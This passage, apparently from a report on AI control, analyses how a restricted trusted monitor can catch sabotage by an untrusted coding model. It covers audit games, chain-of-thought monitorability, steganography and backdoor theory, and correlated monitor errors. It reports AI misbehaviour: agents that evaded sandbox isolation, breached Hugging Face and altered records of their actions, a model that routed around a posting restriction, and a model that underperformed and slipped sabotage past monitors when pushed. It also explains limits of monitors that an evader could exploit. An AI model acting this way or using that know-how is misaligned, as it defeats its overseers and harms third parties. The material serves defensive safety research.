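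An inspector can escape this by announcing a false-alarm rate and credibly committing to it. At the right rate, the adversary gains nothing by breaking the rules, and Avenhaus shows that compliance is then an equilibrium. The adversary's knowledge of the threshold helps the inspector here, because a threshold can't deter someone who doesn't know about it.

The library's ability to deter sabotage depends on the detection rate, D. If the loss from false alarms is small, sabotage isn't worthwhile as long as the loss from detection is more than (1 − D)/D times the gain from success. At a detection rate of 37 per cent, the loss has to be more than 1.7 times the gain. At 2 per cent, it has to be more than 49 times the gain, and the library may have no penalty that large.

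These games also apply to an audit budget that must cover a period of time. Suppose the library can run only one thorough audit in two weeks. The saboteur gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 from a detected one and gets nothing if it behaves. If the audit always took place in the first week, the saboteur could safely commit a violation in the second. The library's best strategy is to audit in the first week with probability one third and otherwise in the second, which limits the saboteur's average gain to one third.

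*Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies longer versions and finds that if the inspector openly commits to such a random schedule, the other side complies for as long as inspections remain. The library should therefore hide from the untrusted model when the week's 20 reviews are used up. According to a talk abstract published by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, the method also works when some violations are worth more than others. The library wouldn't know how many violations had already succeeded, but under reasonable assumptions the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on that number.

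### Damage that does not show

For the library, the weakest assumption is that anyone can tell from a change how much damage it would do. The quiet change is a routine edit to the reminder code. If its planted fault only delays some reminders, a low damage score is correct and the library loses little by missing it. But if the fault makes some reminders include another reader's details, the change would be worth 3 to the saboteur, while the monitor would still score it as a routine edit worth 1.

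The saboteur would submit nothing else. By flagging all routine edits, the library would lose 15.3 to false alarms and gain at most 4, so the change goes through and earns 3. If the library went on flagging half of the account edits, its payoff would be −3.9, the same as that of the monitor that flagged only help pages and lower than if the library flagged nothing.

If the hidden fault works only 60 per cent of the time, it is worth 1.8 to the saboteur. The library then flags 30 per cent of account edits, the saboteur's payoff is 1.8 and the library's is −2.34, compared with −3 if it flags nothing. The monitor is still useful because open damage is worth more to the saboteur than hidden damage, but the monitor's value shrinks as the saboteur gets better at hiding damage.

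An unrestricted monitor has an advantage here that the game leaves out. Asking how someone might disguise a leak as a reminder is one way to notice that the reminder code could cause a leak. The restricted monitor may ask what the code can reach, but it is more likely to accept the obvious answer. (Some harm doesn't show in an action at all, and neither monitor would find it.)

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019) models the opposite extreme, an adversary that has no preference among harmful actions and only wants to get past the classifier. It can alter its action, but not so much that the action no longer serves its purpose. The classifier maximises its detection rate under a cap on false alarms, which is similar to a fixed audit budget. Scoring actions by damage would not help, since every harmful action counts the same. Detection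 depends instead on how the adversary alters its actions, and a restricted monitor may not work that out.

Real sabotage presumably lies between the two games. The library can move it towards the first by limiting what routine code can do. In the example with three kinds of change, the saboteur's payoff equals the reward of the most damaging action that is too common to flag. If the library halved the reward of routine edits to 0.5, the saboteur's payoff would fall to 0.5 and the library's would improve from −1.9 to about −1.6. Blocking the reminder program from every reader's details except the recipient's would lower the reward of hidden faults as well as visible ones, because a fault can't leak records that the program can't open.

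## Choosing what the monitor reads: actions or reasoning

So far, the library's monitor has read only a task description and a finished code change. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called the chain of thought. If the library can obtain this text, the monitor may read there that the fault in the quiet change is deliberate. The monitor then doesn't need to work out how a saboteur would disguise a leak, so the restriction hinders it much less.

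The more often a saboteur's reasoning reveals the sabotage, the less the restriction reduces detection. In the Gaussian example with 100 features and 20 reviews per 1,000 changes, the monitor detected 48 per cent of sabotage with a correct guess about the saboteur and 4 per cent with an anomaly score. Suppose the restricted monitor does no better than the anomaly score, which is its worst case. Suppose also that a share r of harmful changes comes with incriminating reasoning, and that either monitor catches all of these with hardly any extra reviews. The detection rate is then r + 0.48(1 − r) without the restriction and r + 0.04(1 − r) with it, so the restriction lowers the detection rate by 0.44(1 − r).

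| Harmful changes with incriminating reasoning | Correct guess about the saboteur | Restricted monitor | Cost of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.8% | 90.4% | 4.4 points |
| 50% | 74.0% | 52.0% | 22.0 points |
| 10% | 53.2% | 13.6% | 39.6 points |
| None | 48.0% | 4.0% | 44.0 points |

Incriminating reasoning also makes an alert more believable. Suppose one change in 10,000 is harmful, and half of the harmful changes come with incriminating reasoning. Suppose also that one honest change in 10,000 has reasoning that looks just as bad, perhaps because the model considered a shortcut and rejected it. Then one in three alerts based on such reasoning is real, compared with one in 270 for the best score based on actions. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that a change is honest, since it only halves the odds of sabotage.

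Most versions of the restriction let the monitor use this evidence. A monitor with filtered training data can still interpret a sentence like "nobody will notice this", and a monitor that treats its work as ordinary code review should detect reasoning that conflicts with the task. The ban on modelling minds is the exception, because it would limit the monitor to searching for fixed phrases.

### Why a model writes down its plans

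*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. It gives two reasons, necessity and propensity, to expect a model's written reasoning to be revealing.

Transformers, the design behind nearly all leading language models, have to write out their reasoning when a task takes a long enough series of steps. A transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes something down and reads it again. The written reasoning therefore serves as the model's working memory. People can usually understand it because the model learned to write from human text.

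Propensity is a model's habit of thinking aloud even when the task doesn't require it. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning, and they cite work suggesting that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they read reasoning than when they read only actions. Much of the earlier work used less capable models as monitors, with no special training, which is encouraging for a library whose trusted monitor is weak.

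A model's need to reason in writing is better protection than its habit of doing so, because the model might drop the habit if it learned that someone was reading. But only difficult tasks create that need, and even then the part the model writes down may be the harmless part. A model probably has to plan at length to copy itself to another computer unnoticed, while changing one character in the reminder code may take no planning. A restricted monitor most needs help with inconspicuous changes like this, but they are also the kind of sabotage that a model least needs to reason about in writing.

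### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. In practice, this means the graders should not see the model's chain of thought.

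Suppose a model can't solve a task but can cheat for 1 point, and the grader deducts 1 point if it reads a plan to cheat in the model's reasoning. Cheating openly then earns 0, the same as giving up, while cheating without mentioning it earns 1, so training favours silent cheating. If the grader sees only the result, both kinds of cheating earn 1 and the model gains nothing by hiding its plan. The model still learns to cheat, but a monitor can read the plan in its reasoning.

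Some training pressure reaches the reasoning anyway. Korbak and colleagues note that largely the same part of the model may produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can also affect the reasoning. People who rate answers may also see the reasoning and prefer models whose reasoning looks nice. Developers may use a monitor to find and fix tasks that encourage cheating, which over many training runs could leave mainly the cheating that the monitor can't detect.

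### Measuring what the reasoning gives away

Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing, especially when it misbehaves. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade two parts of it that are easy to measure, legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning includes the steps that led to the answer). Neither grade would show whether the quiet change was deliberate, because an honest mistake also appears in the code without any explanation.

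In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published tests that measure monitorability more directly. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (October 2026) used six of them on 12 models. Four of the six try to influence the model's answers. One adds a hint to a difficult science question, one tells the model to answer questions about dangerous knowledge wrongly on purpose, one adds personal information that could sway a recommendation, and one suggests a wrong moral judgement. The researchers run each question with and without the influence to see whether it changes the model's behaviour. A separate monitor then reads the reasoning, but not the final answer, and judges whether the influence shows.

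In these tests, the monitor also receives information about the task and a specific property to look for. A good result therefore means that the evidence is in the reasoning, but not that a monitor would look for it without being told to, which is the harder part of the library's problem.

A related measure is controllability, or how well a model can shape its reasoning when told to. Bishop (2026), in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*, reported on an OpenAI study from March that gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. The models mostly failed to follow them. This seemed reassuring, since a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning will presumably struggle to keep a plan out of it.

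The October study tested that inference by comparing controllability with monitorability across its 12 models. The relationship depended on the kind of control and the monitorability test used. With only 12 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Controllability seems useful as a warning sign, but it can't replace a direct test of monitorability.

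### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, put the rise in controllability at 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's documentation reports lower monitorability at most lengths of output, so shorter outputs don't fully explain the decline.

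The online post *Astra is hard to monitor* summarizes documentation that describes two kinds of test. In ordinary conditions, the testers don't interfere with the signals the model gives the monitor. In adversarial conditions, they push the model to evade the monitor. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes get certain kinds of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The company saw no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and inferred that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The quiet change is one of these tasks.

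These results measure what Astra can do when told to evade. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The flag count alone doesn't show that Astra misbehaved less, because the count would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitor caught only half as much of it. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would need to know the monitor's detection rate for each model.

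The cause of the decline is also uncertain. Astra uses a looped transformer, which repeats some of its layers and so can do more steps before it writes anything down. Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025 that designs with more unwritten reasoning could make monitoring harder. Forkast blames the design for making Astra's reasoning less legible. But several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were mainly alarmed by the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Whatever the cause, keeping graders away from the reasoning did not prevent the decline.

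Switching the library from Sol to Astra would lower r and make the restriction a greater disadvantage, even with the same monitor. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes a related recommendation, to test what dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning.

### Watching a whole sequence of actions

Even clear reasoning helps only if a monitor reads enough of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff had told it to post some results only to the company's Slack. The model spent about an hour getting around a restriction, then published the results on a public website, as the task's own instructions suggested. Earlier models had given up at the restriction.

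In another case, each step looked acceptable, but together the steps led to something nobody would have approved. The model said openly, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around a control. A monitor would not have needed a theory of evasion to notice this, but one that judged each action separately could still have approved every step.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence. This monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. For example, they missed a failed attempt to get into other employees' computing jobs.

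This is fairly weak evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI tested the safeguards on the same failures it had studied to design them, and it didn't publish detection or false-alarm rates. The replays also didn't always reproduce the original behaviour. It is more encouraging that OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, though it could only report what someone had noticed.

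The library could copy the basic idea by having its monitor read a week of related changes together. The monitor would assess their combined effect, which the restriction allows as long as the monitor doesn't search for ways to evade itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running an internal test of whether the models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. Each copy of a model, or agent, was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were mainly looking for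 information about how the test scored their work.

People and security tools noticed parts of this several times. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not learn how significant this was |
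| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | A monitoring alert followed the failure of a shared service | Staff rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the attack without knowing who was behind it | It contained the attack, told the police and published a notice |
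| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came eight days after the breach began on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described earlier signs that the company had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

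OpenAI already used monitors that read reasoning for many of its main training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But OpenAI had expanded the system since the incident, and it used hindsight to make the monitors in its later reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour. A monitor developed without that hindsight might have taken longer to raise an alert.

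A monitor that focused on actions might also have done well. OpenAI has a tool in which a second model reviews certain risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested.

So the incident is mainly evidence about missing monitors and late responses. A restricted monitor could have recognised agents breaking into another company's computers, especially when the agents were writing about it. A better monitor would not have helped if staff had responded to its alert as they did on 27 June, when they understood much of what was happening and let the run continue.

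OpenAI's new rules deal with both problems. The company now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools, and on every use of tools by models in Astra's class. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Using monitors more widely in training carries the risk that Korbak and colleagues described if developers keep removing only the cheating that the monitors can detect.

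### What the incident leaves untested

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied were interested in altering the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent did so on a small scale. The agents showed no interest in altering their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues tentatively suggest that this may be because OpenAI avoids training on that reasoning.

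In this case, the reasoning was probably a more reliable record than the actions. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. A monitor that reads only actions should at least get its record from a system that the untrusted model can't change.

The incident provides very little evidence about a model hiding from its monitor. The adversarial tests of Astra are closer to that case, and the monitors sometimes failed in them. But those tests don't show how much the restriction weakens a monitor. If the reasoning contains no trace of the plan, even a monitor that is allowed to consider evasion has to find the sabotage in the actions, and it may also fail.

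Reading the reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on copies of Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, because most were extremely long. They found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. The copy of Sol that reviewed this did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second copy then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

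A model could fool the library's monitor in the same way with a long, reasonable explanation of why a reminder needs to touch the password code. The library could guard against this by having the monitor score each change before it sees any reasoning, then letting the reasoning raise the score but never lower it. This would cause some extra false alarms, since an honest explanation could no longer clear an odd-looking change, but the password change would keep its high score however well the model argued for it.

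## Recognising what no monitor can detect

Some sabotage would get past any monitor, so the restriction does not cause all of a restricted monitor's misses. In the Gaussian example with 20 reviews per 1,000 changes, even the score based on a correct guess about the saboteur missed 52 per cent of harmful changes, and no other score computed from the same features could have missed fewer. Lifting the restriction, which raised the miss rate by up to 44 percentage points there, would not prevent those misses. In practice, the share of misses caused by the restriction depends on what the saboteur is hiding.

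### Hidden messages

The standard example in the study of hidden messages comes from Simmons (1984), *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*. Two prisoners want to plan an escape. A warden reads every letter between them and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds a coded letter, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary. In the library, the untrusted model is one prisoner, another model or a later session is the other, and the monitor is the warden.

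Simmons studied messages that carry extra bits to prove they are genuine. He showed that the sender and receiver could use some of these bits for a secret message without affecting the visible one, though this weakens the proof. If they use 8 of 20 bits, a forger's chance of guessing correctly rises from about one in a million to one in 4,096. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, he added that, under quite reasonable conditions, detecting that the secret channel exists can be as hard as breaking the underlying cryptography.

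Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a later version of a 1998 paper, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. Innocent texts follow one probability distribution and texts with a hidden message follow another, and ε is the relative entropy between the two, in bits. The warden can process a text in any way he likes, but no processing makes the two distributions easier to tell apart than they already were. If he has a false-alarm rate α and misses a share β of the hidden messages, then

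α log₂(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/β) ≤ ε.

If the warden raises no false alarms, the first term is zero and the inequality reduces to log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, so β is at least 2^(−ε). At ε = 0.1, he misses at least 93 per cent of the messages.

The library accepts a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent, which raises the achievable detection rate only a little. At ε = 0.1, it can detect at most about 12 per cent of hidden messages. Flagging texts at random with the same false-alarm rate would catch 2 per cent, so for messages hidden this well the restriction lowers the detection rate by at most about 10 percentage points.

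When ε = 0, innocent text and text with hidden messages have identical distributions. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for every text, so even a warden who knows the prisoners' whole strategy does no better than chance. Cachin showed that secure schemes exist if innocent text meets certain conditions.

A small ε protects a saboteur less as the number of texts grows. The relative entropies of independent texts add up, so 50 texts with ε = 0.1 give a total of 5 bits. A warden who judges all 50 together could then miss as few as 2^(−5), or about 3 per cent, of senders who hide a message in every text. He can get near that limit only if he knows roughly what to look for, so the restriction could matter a good deal over a long record. At ε = 0, the total stays at zero however many texts he reads.

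The distributions don't have to be close if the warden has limited computing power. Cryptographers have proved that senders can hide messages from every practical test if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they exist.

None of this shows that a language model would manage such a thing unaided. The two sides need a shared secret, and the sender needs an accurate idea of what innocent text looks like. A model is better placed than a prisoner to meet the second requirement, because the text that counts as innocent may be whatever the model normally writes. A message also does no damage until someone acts on it, and the monitor may be able to see that action.

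### Hidden faults

A fault in code is harder to hide perfectly than a message, because its effect depends on the code, not on a secret known to the reader. If the saboteur's changes had exactly the same distribution as honest ones, they would contain the same faults that honest authors make by mistake, equally often. The library would be no worse off than with an honest, careless programmer, unless an outsider learned where the faults were and exploited them. To do more damage, the saboteur has to make changes that depart from the honest distribution.

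The library also doesn't need to know whether a fault is deliberate. Suppose one honest reminder change in 200 contains a fault like the one in the quiet change. A monitor that recognises such faults can send them all to a programmer, which takes about five reviews per 1,000 changes, and the quiet change will be among them. If a monitor misses it, the monitor probably lacked the skill or didn't look in the right place, and the restriction may well be the reason.

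Cryptography can make a fault much harder to find, because two programs may behave differently even though no practical test can tell them apart. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved results of this kind for trained models in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get the decision it wants on any application by altering the application very slightly.

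If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the result covers every kind of model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. Without the key, the bank can't feasibly find any application on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers.

If the bank can inspect all the model's weights and training data, the result covers only two simple methods of training networks with one hidden layer. For these methods, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one. The proof for one method assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. The proof for the other method assumes that nobody can efficiently find a fully connected group planted in a large random network of points.

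Goldwasser and colleagues present the result for full inspection as a proof of concept. Developers usually train a network further after random initialisation, and it is an open question whether this kind of backdoor could survive that training, though the kind hidden only from queries can. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. An unrestricted monitor that inspected the model in advance would face that risk too.

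Some backdoors lack this protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. Kaneko proves that if a training procedure can teach the model the secret condition from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs examples that set off the backdoor, and a library would be unlikely to have these before the first incident. The proof also covers only reconstructing a backdoor, not noticing that one exists.

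### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

Inspecting a model in advance is the defender's hardest task. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked instead whether a defender could recognise the input that activates a backdoor (the trigger) when it arrives.

The problem is set up as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function f, and an input x* is then drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker then makes an altered version of f that gives a different answer at x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with x*, and has to say which. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could make the two cases look alike, and no defence would work.

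With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on how rich the class of possible functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender repeatedly learns a replacement function from a small random sample of the original's answers, then lets the replacements vote on the suspicious input. Small samples rarely include an altered answer, so the vote usually matches the unaltered function. By the proof's bound, if the VC dimension is 10 and the alteration affects one input in 100,000, the defender can win about 99.8 per cent of the time.

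That method can take far too long to run, but an efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the class. There is no efficient defence for computer programs in general. Christiano and colleagues prove that, for circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defender does meaningfully better than tossing a coin. Their proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled.

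Defending a decision tree takes very little computation. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If inputs are random strings of bits, about one in a million reaches a given leaf 20 tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, less than 0.1 per cent of inputs therefore reach a leaf 20 or more tests deep.

Suppose the attacker may alter at most one answer in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The altered region contains every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both the original tree and the altered one. Its share of all inputs is at least 2^(−(a + b)), where a and b are the depths of the two leaves, so a + b must be at least 40. The original leaf is almost always less than 20 deep, and the altered one must then be more than 20 deep. A defender who flags every input that goes that deep catches more than 99.9 per cent of triggers,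 with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent.

One defence compares an answer with what similar functions would give, and the other checks whether the answer came from a rarely used part of the tree. Neither requires reasoning about what the attacker intends, so a restricted monitor could use both. The impossibility result for circuits also applies to unrestricted monitors, so in this theory, at least, the restriction makes no difference.

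Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates in training and misbehaves later. They admit the analogy is flawed because nobody picks such a model's trigger at random. They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, though trained networks may be obscure in a looser sense. But developers have a full record of the training, which might give them enough information to find the trigger anyway.

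### From trained models to source code

These results apply only partly to the library's code changes. Goldwasser and colleagues' result depends on weights looking random even in an honest model, but a programmer can ask what each line of code is for and reject a passage that has no clear purpose.

The impossibility result for circuits is closer to source code, since a circuit can represent any program with inputs of a fixed size. It rules out an efficient method that finds the trigger in every program. But the library's maintainers don't have to accept every program. They can send back any change that a reviewer can't follow, and an honest author can usually rewrite it more plainly. The quiet change, by contrast, is one wrong character in readable code, which is hard to find because there are so many characters to check.

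The positive results don't carry over neatly either, because readers' accounts are not random strings of bits and the reminder program is not a simple tree. The library could still record how often each branch of the program runs and have someone inspect the branches that almost never run. This would raise false alarms, because honest programs also contain rare branches, such as those for leap years. It could also miss some backdoors. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a formula that contains a trigger even though random inputs produce no rare pattern at any single step.

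### Collusion and shared blind spots

If one monitor misses too many harmful changes, adding a second can help, but how much depends on how often the two miss the same changes. If each misses a share m of harmful changes and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is m² + ρm(1 − m). The table shows this share when each monitor misses 20 per cent.

| Correlation between misses | Both monitors miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
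|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The second monitor also uses part of the audit budget. In the Gaussian example, halving the 20 reviews lowers the detection rate of a monitor with a correct guess from 48 to 37 per cent. If the library gives ten reviews to each of two such monitors, they catch about 60 per cent between them when their misses are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, they catch about 49 per cent, so the second monitor adds almost nothing. (They would do slightly better if their false alarms overlapped, because that would free some reviews.)

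Software engineers have met this problem before. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and take a majority vote. In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. According to Ganssle, an engineer who edits a newsletter on embedded software, 27 programmers each wrote a version to the same requirements, and each version went through a million tests. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

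Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify the assumption when the required failure rate is extremely low. The library would face this problem quite soon. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two monitors jointly miss fewer than one in 10,000 harmful changes, it would have to test about 30,000 harmful changes without a single joint miss.

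Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

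This matters when pairing a monitor with a worker as well as when pairing two monitors. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the marker's own company. If a library's monitor and worker come from the same developer, the monitor might similarly accept faulty code that it would have written itself.

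*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. An average correlation of about 0.39 would explain this, since 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) is 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. Neither study tested sabotage review, so the library would have to measure the correlation for its own monitors.

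The models in these tests had no reason to collude. Two colluding monitors could pass the same harmful changes every time, as in the bottom row of the table, and their scores alone would not show whether they had cooperated or shared a blind spot. Lifting the restriction would not help against collusion, because a colluding monitor will pass harmful changes however much information it has about evasion. The restriction may do harm where the monitors are honest. Two monitors that lack the same idea about how a saboteur might work will miss the same changes, so the restriction could raise both the number of misses and the correlation.

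### Changing the work instead of watching it

Where there is a limit to what any monitor can detect, the library can reduce the effect an undetected message or fault could have. It could narrow the channel, rewrite what comes through it or ask for simpler work.

For the reminder task, the library could narrow the channel by having the untrusted model fill in a form with a number of days from 1 to 30. The form carries at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits and contains no code where the model could plant a fault. But the form can't handle a request that its designer didn't foresee, such as sending reminders by text message. The library can also remove the recipient of any hidden message by starting every session afresh and keeping other models away from the code, but then the model can't build on what it learned in earlier sessions.

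Wartime postal censors rewrote messages. One changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The change kept the ordinary meaning but presumably disrupted a hidden message that depended on the exact word. In the library, a formatting program could standardise the layout of the code with almost no effort, and a trusted model could also rewrite the code itself. Neither measure is complete, because cryptographers have proved that some hidden messages can survive limited changes, and a rewrite that faithfully preserves what the code does also preserves any planted fault.

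A rewrite can also add faults. If the trusted model introduced a fault into 1 per cent of the changes, the library would get ten new faults a week. With one harmful change in 10,000, that is 100 accidental faults for every attempt at sabotage.

Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 defence has a similar drawback. It adds random noise to a model's input and averages the answers, which removes backdoors that depend on alterations much smaller than the noise. More noise gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise is added can also design a backdoor that uses a larger alteration.

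Some problems allow a more exact remedy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to find them. In their example, a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results. Each of these three calls uses random-looking inputs, so the total is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The paper extends the idea to problems whose correct answers are close to simple mathematical functions. The library could perhaps use it to calculate fines, but most of its code has no such structure.

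Requiring simpler work is an option in more cases. The library could require the reminder rules to be written as a table with one row for every combination of conditions. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight rows, all of which a programmer can check within the twenty minutes. Twenty conditions give 1,048,576 rows, so the library would have to drop some conditions or return to code that nobody can check completely.

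## Using a red team to supply the anticipation

The library can't turn all its software into forms and small tables, so most changes will still go through a monitor. Before deployment, a red team can work out how someone might get past that monitor and supply its attempts as examples, so the monitor only has to recognise changes that resemble them. In Dalvi and colleagues' spam experiment, a filter with no model of the spammer learned from the decisions of a filter that anticipated the spammer, and then did about as well as that filter.

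This arrangement works when the monitor is allowed to recognise suspicious changes but not to search for evasion plans, unless its training data must also exclude all evasion material.

### From attempts to examples

The red team needs a definition of harm that a programmer can test for. For the library, harm might be any change that lets one reader see another reader's loans. A programmer can confirm this by running the change on a copy of the system with invented readers. An attempt should count only if it also completes the task, because the library would reject a change that didn't work, whatever its score.

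The library then gives the red team what a well-informed saboteur might have: the code, past task descriptions, the monitor's instructions and a copy of the monitor that returns scores. The team writes harmful changes for real past tasks, and the library pairs each with an honest change for the same task. Without these pairs, the monitor might learn to recognise the red team's coding style. Some of the honest changes should contain ordinary mistakes, because real ones do.

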